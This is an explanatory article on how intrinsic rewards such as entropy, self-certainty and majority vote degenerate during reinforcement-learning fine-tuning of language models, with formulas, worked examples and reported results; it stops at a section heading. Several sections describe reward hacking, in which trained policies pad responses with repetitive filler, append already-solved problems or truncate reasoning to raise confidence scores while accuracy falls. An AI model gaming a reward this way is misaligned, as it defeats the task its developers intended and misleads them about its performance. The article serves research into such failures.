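# How intrinsic rewards degenerate in unsupervised language model fine-tuning

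## What is an intrinsic reward, and how is a language model trained on one?

A large language model generates text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a symbol from a fixed vocabulary. The model uses the prompt and the text so far to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A sampling program then draws the next token from those probabilities and appends it to the text. This repeats until the program draws an end marker or the response reaches a length limit. The entropy of the distribution measures how widely the probability is spread across tokens, and it is zero when a single token has all the probability.

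Developers train language models in stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but often handles a question-and-answer format poorly. Supervised fine-tuning on examples of instructions and replies then produces an instruction-tuned model. Many developers add reinforcement learning after that. The model answers prompts, a scoring rule gives each answer a numerical score, the reward, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The language model being trained is called the policy, and each response sampled during training is called a rollout.

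For mathematics and programming, the reward is usually a ground-truth reward, which checks the model's output against something outside the model, such as a known answer or a suite of tests. An intrinsic reward uses only the model's own probabilities, answers or judgements. The term has an older, nearly opposite meaning in classic reinforcement learning. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out that intrinsic rewards there are given for novelty. They push an agent toward unfamiliar states, whereas a reward for confidence concentrates probability on what the model already favours.

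Intrinsic rewards are appealing partly because ground-truth rewards are expensive to produce. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, observe that ground-truth rewards require expert solutions in mathematics, and test suites and an environment to run them in for programming, which limits training on them to a few well-prepared domains. Creative writing and open-ended questions have no answer key. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, give a more ambitious reason. Reliable labels become harder to get once models match or exceed human experts in a field, and a label-free reward might let reinforcement learning scale with unlabelled data as pretraining did.

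### From prompt to update

A training step begins with a batch of prompts. The policy generates several rollouts for each, the reward function scores them, and the optimiser changes the weights slightly, in the direction that makes the better-scoring rollouts more probable and the worse ones less so. The altered policy then generates fresh rollouts for the next batch. Zhao and colleagues used 128 problems per step and 7 rollouts per problem, so each of their updates drew on 896 responses. The optimiser is trying to maximise this quantity:

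$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q)}\big[\,u(q,o)\,\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid q)\big]$$

Here $q$ is the prompt, $o$ is a rollout, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with weights $\theta$, and $u$ is the reward. The first term is the average reward. The second is the KL penalty, which uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the policy has moved from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the model from before training. This divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The coefficient $\beta$ controls the strength of the penalty, and Zhao and colleagues set it to 0.005 by default.

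Training on known answers fits the same formula with a different $u$. A ground-truth reward function stays fixed throughout training, but an intrinsic reward usually depends on $\theta$, so each update to the policy also changes the reward function that will score the next batch.

Several of the methods below optimise this objective with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older algorithm it derives from, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares the rollouts for one prompt with each other. If $G$ rollouts earn rewards $u_1,\dots,u_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

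$$\hat A_i=\frac{u_i-\mathrm{mean}(u_1,\dots,u_G)}{\mathrm{std}(u_1,\dots,u_G)}$$

which is the reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. A positive advantage pushes up the probability of the tokens in that rollout, and a negative one pushes it down. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, so a decisive line of algebra and a stray filler phrase receive equal credit. GRPO also clips the ratio between new and old token probabilities, which limits how much a single update can gain by moving far.

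In an invented example of how the formula works, the policy produces four rollouts for the prompt "What is 17 × 6?". The confidence reward is a score that is higher when the model's next-token predictions are more concentrated.

| Rollout | Tokens | Answer | Confidence reward | Advantage | Ground-truth reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 102 | 2.0 | −1.34 | 1 | +1 |
| B | 45 | 102 | 2.1 | −0.45 | 1 | +1 |
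| C | 30 | 112 | 2.2 | +0.45 | 0 | −1 |
| D | 10 | 92 | 2.3 | +1.34 | 0 | −1 |

The four confidence rewards average 2.15, so the deviations from the mean are −0.15, −0.05, +0.05 and +0.15. Their squares average 0.0125, and the square root of that, about 0.112, is the standard deviation. Dividing −0.15 by 0.112 gives −1.34 for rollout A, and the rest follow. In this group the confidence reward favours the ten-token wrong answer most and the fullest correct one least, the reverse of what the answer key would do. (A vote among the four rollouts would side with the key here, since 102 is the only answer that occurs twice.)

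If the gaps shrink a hundredfold, so that the rewards are 2.000, 2.001, 2.002 and 2.003, the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor and the advantages stay the same. The advantages depend only on where each rollout stands relative to its group, not on the absolute level of the rewards or the width of their spread. So when nothing larger separates the rollouts, a difference in the third decimal place that comes from length and is unrelated to quality can decide the direction of an update. Random differences of that size would tend to cancel over many prompts, but the effect accumulates if shorter rollouts (or longer ones) consistently score slightly higher.

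When the reward is 0 or 1 and every rollout for a prompt earns the same score, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update except through the KL penalty. Confidence scores are continuous and rarely tie, so they produce advantages of ordinary size even for a prompt that the policy already answers correctly every time.

### Confidence, agreement and self-judgement

He et al. sort intrinsic rewards into "certainty-based" rewards, or more plainly confidence rewards, and "ensemble-based" rewards, or agreement rewards. Their study mostly leaves out a third family, in which the model grades its own work.

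The four confidence-based methods covered here use similar scores, but the differences between them matter a good deal. Intuitor, from Zhao and colleagues, rewards self-certainty, which is the average divergence between a uniform distribution over the vocabulary and the model's next-token distribution. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents EM-RL, which uses negative entropy as its only reward. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents RENT, which also rewards low token entropy, averaged over the response. *Confidence Is All You Need* (Li, Skripkin and colleagues, 2025) presents RLSC, which weights each response by the probability the model assigns to the whole response.

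The standard agreement method is test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL). Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sample 64 responses to a question, extract the final answer from each, and treat the most common answer as the label. A response gets a reward of 1 if it gives that answer and 0 otherwise, and the update uses 32 of the 64 responses. The method needs answers that a program can extract and compare, so it suits mathematics far better than essays.

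In the self-judgement family, the model judges its own responses. Yang and colleagues describe Self-Rewarding Language Models, in which one model writes several responses, scores them, and trains on pairs made from the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. They also describe SSR-Zero, in which a single pretrained model alternates between translating and grading translations. They treat such systems as a boundary case because many still depend on human-written prompts, a judging format that people designed, or earlier supervised training.

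All three families of intrinsic reward assume that the model's confidence, consensus or verdict correlates with correctness. The scoring does not test this assumption during training.

### The early gains

Strong results came quickly and drew attention to the approach. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, Alibaba's three-billion-parameter base model, on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They did one training run with Intuitor and another with GRPO on the known answers, using identical settings. They then measured accuracy on MATH500, a 500-problem test set from the same source, and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

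| Qwen2.5-3B | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.673 | 0.544 |
| Intuitor, after 10 steps | 0.811 | 0.618 |
| GRPO with answers, after 10 steps | 0.758 | 0.596 |
| Intuitor, final | 0.792 | 0.612 |
| GRPO with answers, final | 0.826 | 0.636 |

Intuitor achieved most of the improvement that supervised training did, without using any answer keys. It outperformed the supervised model on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark unrelated to the training data, where its accuracy rose from 0.093 to 0.153 while the supervised model finished at 0.085.

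After ten steps, Intuitor scored higher than GRPO on both mathematics tests and slightly higher than its own final scores. Its later decline was small (three problems out of 500 on MATH500, roughly 25 out of 1,319 on GSM8K) and could be noise, but the supervised GRPO run kept improving over the same period. A full pass over the 7,500 problems takes about 58 steps at this batch size, so Intuitor made all its gains on these two tests in roughly the first fifth of a pass.

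Other groups reported gains on a similar scale. With RLSC, Li and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 51.4% to 72.6% on MATH500 in 10 or 20 steps, using 16 samples per question. With TTRL, Zuo and colleagues raised the same model from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems. They trained on the test questions themselves, without the answers, so that figure measures adaptation to those questions, although they found gains on other benchmarks too. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* reports substantial improvement from one unlabelled example and about ten gradient steps. That experiment used a model pretrained from scratch on decontaminated data, to guard against test questions having leaked into pretraining.

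Some of this improvement is plainly better formatting rather than better reasoning. Under a chat-style prompt, the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B base model scored 0.002 on GSM8K because it mostly produced repetitive nonsense. Intuitor raised the score to 0.711, but that doesn't show that the model learned arithmetic during training. Li and colleagues similarly report that their own starting model often failed to function properly under direct evaluation.

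Prabhudesai and colleagues ran a control that rewarded the model only for putting its answer in the required format. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy rose from 0.762 to 0.774 with the format reward and to 0.823 with RENT. On GSM8K, where the model already scored 0.906, the format reward did slightly better than RENT (0.913 against 0.911). RENT therefore gives an instruction-tuned model a real gain beyond formatting on MATH500, the harder benchmark. For base models, the large reported jumps in accuracy overstate the gain beyond formatting, probably by a lot.

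### What counts as collapse

Problems appear with longer training. When He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on a majority-vote reward, accuracy at first matched or beat that of a parallel run trained on known answers, but later it fell while the reward kept rising. Sometimes such a decline is gradual and the outputs still look normal. In other cases the outputs degenerate in recognisably different ways.

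*Length collapse* is a fall in response length that removes the reasoning the task needs. Shorter responses are a symptom only if accuracy falls too, since a model can also shorten its responses by dropping padding. Li and colleagues, for example, present the shorter answers from RLSC as a benefit.

*Repetition collapse* is a drift toward repeated tokens, phrases or filler. It often increases average response length, the opposite of length collapse.

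*Answer collapse* is a drift toward the same final answer whatever the prompt. An agreement reward is meant to push the rollouts for any one prompt toward a single answer, but the failure begins when that answer stops depending on the prompt. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025), which introduced a reward for agreement in meaning, warned early of a related problem, in which a model might settle on confident but wrong answers from the most frequent cluster without careful reasoning.

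These failures can overlap. For example, a policy that prints one character for every prompt shows both repetition and answer collapse. He et al. use "model collapse" for the breakdown of intrinsic-reward training in general, but elsewhere the term usually refers to the degradation of models pretrained on text that earlier models generated.

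## Which outputs score highest under each confidence reward?

Every confidence reward is computed from the model's next-token probabilities at each position of a response. The rewards differ in which probabilities they use and how they combine them, and these differences determine whether a short answer, a full derivation or a page of filler scores highest.

Let $y$ be a response of $T$ tokens from a model with a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. Let $p_t(v)$ be the probability the model gives to token $v$ at position $t$, given the prompt $x$ and the tokens before that position. Let $y_t$ be the token sampled at position $t$. All logarithms are natural.

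| Score | Formula | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | $\prod_t p_t(y_t)$ | RLSC |
| Summed log-probability | $\sum_t \log p_t(y_t)$ | the logarithm of the score above |
| Length-normalised log-probability | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log p_t(y_t)$ | EM-RL, as later comparisons print it |
| Negative token entropy | $-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(p_t)$ | RENT, EM-RL |
| Self-certainty | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}(U\,\Vert\,p_t)$ | Intuitor |
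| Probability disparity | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \big(p_t^{(1)}-p_t^{(2)}\big)$ | RLSF |

Here $H(p_t)=-\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$ is the entropy at position $t$, $U$ is the uniform distribution, which gives every token probability $1/V$, and $p_t^{(1)}$ and $p_t^{(2)}$ are the largest and second-largest probabilities at position $t$. RLSF stands for reinforcement learning from self-feedback. He and colleagues define it with a sum over only the tokens of the final answer. The table uses the version from Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, which applies the same margin to the whole response.

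Jin and colleagues also point out that entropy, self-certainty and disparity depend on the distribution at each position, not on the token the sampler drew from it. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.97 and another 0.03. If the sampler draws the unlikely one, the log-probability at that position is −3.5 instead of −0.03, but the other three scores there don't change. An improbable token affects those three scores only by changing the context for later positions.

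When $y_t$ is sampled from $p_t$, the expected value of $\log p_t(y_t)$ is $-H(p_t)$, so the log-probability score is a noisy, single-sample estimate of the negative-entropy score.

### Three responses to one prompt

An invented example shows what dividing by length does. Response A is a worked solution of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.8. Response B is a bare answer of 20 tokens, each with probability 0.6. Response C is A followed by 800 repeated tokens, each with probability 0.99.

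| Response | Tokens | Sequence probability | Summed log-probability | Length-normalised log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 4 × 10⁻²⁰ | −44.6 | −0.223 |
| B | 20 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | −10.2 | −0.511 |
| C | 1,000 | 1 × 10⁻²³ | −52.7 | −0.053 |

The sum for A is 200 × log 0.8 = 200 × (−0.2231), and the others are calculated the same way. B has by far the highest sum, although the model assigned a lower probability to each of its tokens than to any token in A. Probabilities are at most 1, so their logarithms are at most 0, and an additional token can never raise the sum. Zhao and colleagues make the same point about the unnormalised score, and add that the effect is strongest for long chains of reasoning.

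Dividing the log-probability by length ranks C first and B last. If GRPO scores the three outputs as one group, the summed log-probability gives advantages of +1.39 for B, −0.48 for A and −0.91 for C, while the length-normalised version gives +1.11 for C, +0.21 for A and −1.31 for B. C contains all of A, and a ground-truth reward would score them equally if it extracted the same final answer from both.

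An extra token raises the average whenever its log-probability is above the average so far. For response A, that means any token with a probability above 0.8. Adding 200 filler tokens at 0.99 to A raises its score from −0.223 to −0.117, and adding 800 instead raises it to −0.053. Each additional filler token still raises the score, but by less each time, because the score can never exceed log 0.99, about −0.010.

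He and colleagues suggest that normalising by length would probably mitigate raw probability's bias towards short responses, and it does remove the automatic penalty on each extra token. But in the same passage they explain that rewards averaged across a response, including length-normalised log-probability, encourage a model to pad the response with repetitive text.

The second bias is toward predictable tokens rather than length itself. A response of five tokens, each with probability 0.97, has a length-normalised score of −0.030, which is higher than C's. A response can raise its score either by adding filler or by leaving out everything difficult.

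The other averaged scores mostly give the same result on this example. A token with probability 0.8 has an entropy of at least 0.50, even if all the remaining probability sits on one alternative. A token with probability 0.99 has an entropy of at most about 0.18 in a vocabulary of 150,000. The filler in C therefore lowers the average entropy, however the model spreads the leftover probability. The disparity is between 0.6 and 0.8 for A's tokens, between 0.2 and 0.6 for B's, and at least 0.98 for the filler, so C comes first again. If the disparity covers only the tokens of the final answer, as in He and colleagues' formula for RLSF, filler after the answer doesn't affect the score. Self-certainty can't be computed from these probabilities alone.

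### What the KL penalty does to these rankings

A ranking does not determine how hard a reward pushes. He and colleagues use a standard result for this. If the reward function $r$ stayed fixed, the policy that best traded reward against the KL penalty would be

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

With Zhao and colleagues' default of $\beta=0.005$, rewarding raw sequence probability barely changes the weight of each response. B's weight is multiplied by exp(0.000037/0.005), or about 1.007. The effect is this small because the probabilities of whole responses are tiny compared with the penalty coefficient $\beta$.

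Length-normalised log-probability has a much stronger effect on the same three responses. The reference model makes C about 3,000 times less likely than A. Dividing the reward gap of 0.170 by the penalty coefficient of 0.005 gives 34, so the optimal policy multiplies C's weight relative to A by $e^{34}$, making C roughly 200 billion times more likely than A. No training run reaches that optimum, and the reward function changes as the policy does. But a penalty this small does not hold the policy near its starting point if the reward continues to favour filler.

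GRPO complicates the first result because its advantages do not depend on the absolute size of the rewards. Under raw sequence probability, B's tiny score still becomes an advantage of +1.41, while A and C each get −0.71. A reward that would barely move the exact optimum can therefore produce full-sized updates.

In a proof sketch about sharpening, He and colleagues state that a more probable response always earns a higher reward under a class of intrinsic rewards that includes length-normalised log-probability. In the example, response B is about 10¹⁸ times more probable than C, yet C earns the higher normalised reward. The claim holds for raw sequence probability, and for normalised log-probability when responses have equal length, but not for normalised log-probability across different lengths. A length-normalised reward can therefore push a policy toward complete responses that its starting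 model would almost never have produced.

### Why repeated text is easy to predict

Response C is based on the assumption that the model assigns repeated tokens probabilities close to 1. Researchers knew of this tendency well before they used confidence as a training reward. Zhao and colleagues cite *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, which Holtzman, Buys and colleagues published in 2019, for the correlation between low entropy and repetitive loops. Newer base models still have this tendency. For example, Qwen2.5-1.5B produced repetitive output before Intuitor training.

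Models probably become confident in repetitive text because pretraining data is full of legitimate repetition, such as table rows, refrains, licence notices, variable names in code and a character's name in a story. To predict such text well, a model must learn that a string which appeared recently will often continue as it did before. The first repeat of a phrase is weak evidence for another, but after five copies, most of the recent context points to a sixth. Each copy adds to the evidence for the next, so the probability of the repeated text climbs toward 1.

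Sampling can still break the loop. If each token continues the loop with probability 0.99, the chance of it lasting 800 tokens is about 0.0003, and the average run is around 100 tokens. At 0.999, the chance rises to about 0.45. A small increase in per-token confidence therefore makes long loops common in rollouts, and GRPO can reinforce them only if they are sampled.

Literal repetition is the extreme case of predictable text. A restated question, a second copy of the final answer or a stock closing phrase is also easy to predict, so adding one can raise an output's average confidence.

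*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) reports that most tokens in a chain of thought have low entropy. It calls the small fraction with high entropy forking tokens, because the reasoning can branch there. An average over all tokens therefore mixes these few decision points with a much larger amount of routine text.

Suppose a response has 80 routine tokens with an entropy of 0.05 and 20 forking tokens with an entropy of 1.5. The average is 0.34. There are at least three ways to bring it down to about 0.2:

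- Halving the entropy at every fork gives 0.19. This is the change a designer hopes for, provided the model becomes surer of the right branch.
- Adding 100 routine tokens gives 0.195, and leaves every decision as uncertain as before.
- Deleting ten of the forks gives 0.21, and takes out half of the places where the reasoning could go one way or another.

The reward is nearly the same in all three cases, but the response stays the same length in the first, doubles in length in the second and gets shorter in the third.

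One way to address this problem is to measure entropy over fewer tokens. Prabhudesai and colleagues compared several ways of choosing them and found that confidence in the last few tokens of a response correlated best with accuracy, which makes sense when a response ends with its answer. But the last tokens of response C are all filler, so scoring only those tokens would give a value close to the maximum regardless of what came before. A correlation measured on ordinary responses may not hold for responses that training has shaped to raise the score.

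### How self-certainty differs from entropy

Negative entropy and self-certainty both rise as a distribution becomes more concentrated, and He et al. call them functionally similar. But they can rank distributions very differently, even with a vocabulary of only four tokens.

| Next-token distribution | Entropy | Self-certainty | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| P: (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.168 | 2.08 | 0.96 |
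| Q: (0.97, 0.029998, 0.000001, 0.000001) | 0.135 | 6.41 | 0.94 |
| R: (0.99, 0.0033, 0.0033, 0.0033) | 0.067 | 2.89 | 0.99 |
| S: (0.499999, 0.499999, 0.000001, 0.000001) | 0.693 | 5.87 | 0 |

P and Q both give the top token a probability of 0.97 and differ only in how they distribute the remaining 0.03 among the other tokens. From P to Q, entropy falls slightly, self-certainty triples, and disparity falls slightly because the second most likely token becomes more probable. The log-probability of the top token doesn't change.

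The difference comes from how each reward weights the tokens' log-probabilities. Entropy weights each log-probability by the token's own probability, so a token with a probability of one in a million contributes almost nothing, about 0.00001. Self-certainty gives every token in the vocabulary the same weight, $1/V$. In this example, each one-in-a-million token has a log-probability of −13.8 and a weight of one quarter.

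By entropy, R is the most confident of the four distributions and S is by far the least. Surprisingly, S scores about twice as high as R on self-certainty, even though the model in S is split evenly between two tokens. Self-certainty mainly measures how little probability the model gives to each token in the rest of the vocabulary, and those probabilities can be very low even when the model is split between two good continuations.

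This effect is much larger in a real vocabulary. Jin and colleagues report an average self-certainty of 23.8 early in training. For a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, $\log V$ is 11.9, so the average log-probability across the vocabulary must be about −35.7. A typical token therefore has a probability near 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, and nearly all of the score comes from tokens that the sampler would almost never draw.

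He and colleagues describe self-certainty as less aggressive than direct maximisation of probability. One reason may be that a policy can score highly without ruling out alternative next steps in its reasoning. Zhao and colleagues also argue that a model can raise its self-certainty by writing more detailed steps that make it more confident in its answer. They cite reports that the measure is less biased towards long outputs than entropy or perplexity (the exponential of the negative length-normalised log-probability).

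The self-certainty formula does not protect against padding. Like the other rewards, it is a per-token average, so adding any stretch of text that scores above the response's current average will raise it. Whether repeated text does so depends on how much probability a particular model assigns to unlikely tokens inside a loop compared with inside a derivation, which has to be measured.

### Sums, averages and signs in the literature

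The names of these rewards are less reliable than the formulas, and "trajectory-level entropy" causes the most trouble. In information theory, entropy belongs to a distribution. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) accordingly defines sequence entropy over every response the model could give to a prompt:

$$H_{\mathrm{seq}}=-\sum_{y}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The trajectory-level entropy reward is the log-probability of a sampled response. Its expected value is the negative of the sequence entropy, unless the log-probability is divided by the response's length.

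Papers differ on whether the reward is divided by length. In their text, He and colleagues describe the reward in EM-RL, Agarwal and colleagues' method, as the total log-probability of the sequence, but their table of formulas divides it by the number of tokens. Jin and colleagues also divide by length. Zhao and colleagues describe EM-RL's reward as a negative sum of token entropies. These descriptions suggest, but don't prove, that the original rewards were sums and that later comparisons turned them into averages.

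A summed token entropy has the same bias as a summed log-probability, because each new token adds zero or more to the entropy. Results for "the EM-RL reward" in two papers may therefore come from rewards with opposite biases, depending on whether each reward includes the factor $1/T$.

Several papers also print formulas with the wrong sign. The correct expansion of self-certainty at one position follows directly from the definition of the divergence:

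$$\mathrm{KL}(U\,\Vert\,p)=\sum_v \frac{1}{V}\log\frac{1/V}{p(v)}=-\log V-\frac{1}{V}\sum_v\log p(v)$$

For distribution P above, the logarithms sum to −13.85, and a quarter of that is −3.46, so the result is −1.39 + 3.46, or about 2.08. Jin and colleagues define the reward correctly but then expand it as $\log V+\frac{1}{V}\sum_v\log p(v)$, which is the negative of the correct expression. For P this gives −2.08, but a KL divergence is never negative. The self-certainty values they report are positive, so the error appears to be only in the text.

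Zhao and colleagues define self-certainty correctly. The slip in their paper is in the appendix, where they compare it with a negative-entropy reward and print that reward as

$$-\frac{1}{T\,V}\sum_t\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

The double sum is already negative, so the minus sign in front makes the whole expression positive. It equals the average entropy divided by $V$, and maximising it would make the model *less* certain. The reward they describe in words is

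$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(p_t)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_t\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

He et al. make the same error when they expand the entropy reward in their appendix, and they carry it into the optimal policy they derive. Their prose describes the intended behaviour, in which lower entropy earns a higher reward. In a separate table, they add $\log V$ to self-certainty's cross-entropy term instead of subtracting it.

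Only some of these errors would matter if copied into code. A wrong constant such as $+\log V$ or an extra factor of $1/V$ leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged, but a reversed sign would flip every advantage and train the model toward uncertainty.

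## Do models trained on confidence rewards end up with short or repetitive text?

In most published runs that continued well past the early gains, models ended up producing short or repetitive text, usually whichever the reward formula favours. The evidence is clearest for log-probability and entropy rewards, where two groups using different models and data found much the same failures. Self-certainty is disputed, because the researchers who introduced it as a training reward reported stable runs, but others who trained for longer saw accuracy fall to zero.

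### Log-probability and entropy rewards in the Intuitor tests

Zhao and colleagues tried several alternatives to self-certainty, using GRPO on the MATH problems as before. When they rewarded Qwen2.5-3B for the summed log-probability of its responses, both length and accuracy dropped sharply. (Their text describes the second falling quantity as "the reward". Summed log-probability generally rises as responses shorten, so they almost certainly mean accuracy, which is how the caption to their plot describes it.)

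Dividing the log-probability by length produced the opposite failure. When Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on this reward, its completions grew too long, its accuracy fell and training became unstable. The run without length normalisation used a different model, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the division. The 1.5B model already produced a good deal of repetitive text before training, so GRPO had long, predictable rollouts to reinforce from the first step.

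The most extreme result came from rewarding the same 1.5B model for negative entropy. After a few updates, it answered every prompt with a single repeated character. Zhao and colleagues had expected something like this, reasoning that a base model without enough supervised training could get stuck repeating itself. That is plausible under GRPO. Identical rollouts all get an advantage of zero, so only the KL penalty is left to pull the policy back, and text that never appears in the rollouts can't earn a reward.

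Intuitor had the opposite effect on this model with the same data, reducing the gibberish and shortening the completions. This contrast is the paper's clearest evidence that the choice of confidence score matters, at least early in training. The entropy-trained model's shift toward repeating one character also suggests that the sign error in the paper's printed entropy formula is not in the code, since a reward for high entropy would have pushed the model toward noise.

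Qwen2.5-3B starts out less repetitive, and the entropy reward took longer to degrade it. Zhao and colleagues trained the model twice with identical settings, once with each reward, making two passes over the data each time. Both runs reached similar peak accuracy. The Intuitor run then stayed near its peak, while the entropy run's accuracy declined steadily and its responses got longer.

They also ran a control that gave each response a random reward of 0 or 1, and Qwen2.5-3B's performance still degraded severely. A random reward favours no particular kind of text, so this setup could severely degrade a base model without any incentive toward confidence. Some of the damage in the other runs may therefore come from noisy updates. But noise doesn't easily explain why, on the same 3B model, rewarding summed log-probability shortened the responses and rewarding negative entropy lengthened them.

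### Five rewards on one model

He et al. compared the rewards more systematically. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, in five runs, four with confidence rewards and one with a majority-vote reward. Each step used 64 prompts with 8 rollouts each, and responses were limited to 7,168 tokens. The default settings had no KL penalty and covered one pass over the data, or roughly 270 steps. Because they tuned the settings separately for each reward, a failure is harder to attribute to settings that suited a different reward, but the runs also differ in more than the reward.

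| Reward | He and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Zhao and colleagues, Qwen2.5 base models |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability or its logarithm | Overly brief answers | Rapid fall in length and accuracy (3B) |
| Length-normalised log-probability | Repetition | Overlong responses, unstable training (1.5B) |
| Negative token entropy | Repetition | One repeated character (1.5B); longer responses and steady decline (3B) |
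| Self-certainty | Slow decline, no collapse within one pass | Stable over two passes (3B) |
| Majority vote | Slow decline, no collapse within one pass | Close to training on known answers over one pass (3B) |

The first three rows agree, which is good evidence that whether text gets shorter or longer depends on the formula rather than on a quirk of one model or dataset.

He and colleagues attribute the slower decline under majority voting to its scoring of answers rather than tokens, which avoids direct pressure on the wording. They attribute the slower decline under self-certainty to its gentler pressure, but their tuning runs suggest that the reward may simply have changed the policy very little. Across different numbers of rollouts, self-certainty caused neither collapse nor much improvement, and they describe limited gains as the tradeoff for its stability. A weak effect can't fully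 explain the slower decline, since Intuitor produced large gains within ten steps in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, but He and colleagues used a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶, a third of the value in Zhao and colleagues' table of settings for the smaller models.

### Entropy rewards that did not produce collapse

Prabhudesai and colleagues state that the model trained with RENT, their entropy reward, is not "collapsing to some other reward-hacking behavior". In their plots, accuracy and confidence rise together. They print two responses, one to a problem about ages and one to a problem about an infinite product, and both are short and coherent.

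They started from instruction-tuned models, whereas all the collapses described above began with base models. Their comparison on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct suggests that this matters. RENT, the entropy reward, averaged 0.577 across five benchmarks, slightly above the 0.555 for Intuitor, the supposedly safer reward. Even a random reward left the model at 0.528, a little above its starting average of 0.502, although a random reward had badly damaged Zhao and colleagues' 3B base model. These results fit the idea that supervised training protects a model from degenerate loops, but they don't prove it, because model size, training data and other settings also differed.

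Prabhudesai and colleagues are more cautious in their limitations section, where they warn that overconfidence could make RENT "fail catastrophically" and that deploying such a method without safeguards could be dangerous. They report no run in which RENT failed this way.

EM-RL, the entropy-reward method from Agarwal and colleagues, was also meant for instruction-tuned models, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). Even so, He and colleagues cite the EM-RL paper in one sentence of their introduction, among several that highlight reward hacking and model collapse. They don't describe the outputs.

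Prior training does not always prevent a model from getting worse under an entropy objective. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) reports an experiment with 16 random seeds in which applying entropy minimisation after reinforcement learning steadily lowered a model's average score on four mathematics benchmarks. Doing the two in the opposite order raised it. The paper attributes the decline to late entropy minimisation locking the model into narrow, overconfident outputs. The model lost accuracy, but its outputs did not necessarily become gibberish.

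### Does updating the scorer prevent exploitation?

Self-certainty is computed from a model's probabilities. That model can be a frozen copy from before training or the current policy, which changes at every update. Zhao and colleagues claim, based mainly on one experiment, that using the current policy prevents reward exploitation.

One experiment trained two policies, one with a frozen scorer and one with an updated scorer, using a reduced batch of 224 responses per update. At around update 100, the policy with the frozen scorer learned to add another problem, already solved, after its answer. Its responses became much longer and its validation accuracy collapsed. The extra problem is another form of predictable padding. By then the policy had trained on about 22,400 responses, as many as in 25 steps of the main runs. Training with the updated scorer stayed stable.

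Zhao and colleagues also compared the self-certainty of correct and incorrect responses on MATH500, using a Mann–Whitney U test, which measures whether values in one group tend to exceed those in another. Self-certainty separated right answers from wrong ones better in the policy trained with the updated scorer than in the policies trained on known answers. So confidence was still related to correctness, at least at the end of that run.

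Updating the scorer could plausibly help. A frozen scorer always gives the same text the same score, so the policy can raise its average reward only by writing different text. With an updated scorer, the score for the same text changes during training. As ordinary solutions become more predictable to the policy, an appended problem may lose its advantage over them. The formula doesn't guarantee this, however, because the appended problem can also become more predictable.

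The paper's appendix contains evidence against the general claim. When Zhao and colleagues applied their original recipe, ordinary Intuitor, to larger models, Qwen2.5-7B solved the given problem and then immediately started an unrelated one. It did this even before the first update, and increasingly did so as training progressed. This is nearly the same behaviour as the exploit under the frozen scorer, even though ordinary Intuitor scores responses with the current policy.

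To stabilise the 7B and 14B models, the researchers simplified the system prompt, lowered the learning rate to 1 × 10⁻⁶ and sampled sixteen responses per problem, though their table of settings lists fourteen. The updated scorer was in use both before and after these changes, so it can't explain the improvement. The prompt may matter more than it seems, because the 3B model's system prompt ends with an instruction to stop immediately after the boxed answer, which directly discourages adding a second problem. The prompts for the 1.5B model and the larger models have no such instruction.

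Zhao and colleagues list further failures:

- A learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ made Qwen2.5-7B decline after a short climb, and 1 × 10⁻⁶ prevented this.
- Llama-3.2-3B's base model never rose above near-zero accuracy, probably because it was not used to the chat format.
- Noisy training data, such as incomplete questions, could push a model toward repetitive text, or toward writing problem-like text of its own in place of an answer.

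They say that the damage from noisy data is usually minor and that models recover quickly on cleaner problems. If so, a model that drifts into degenerate text can sometimes recover, unlike the 1.5B model.

### Self-certainty as a direct loss

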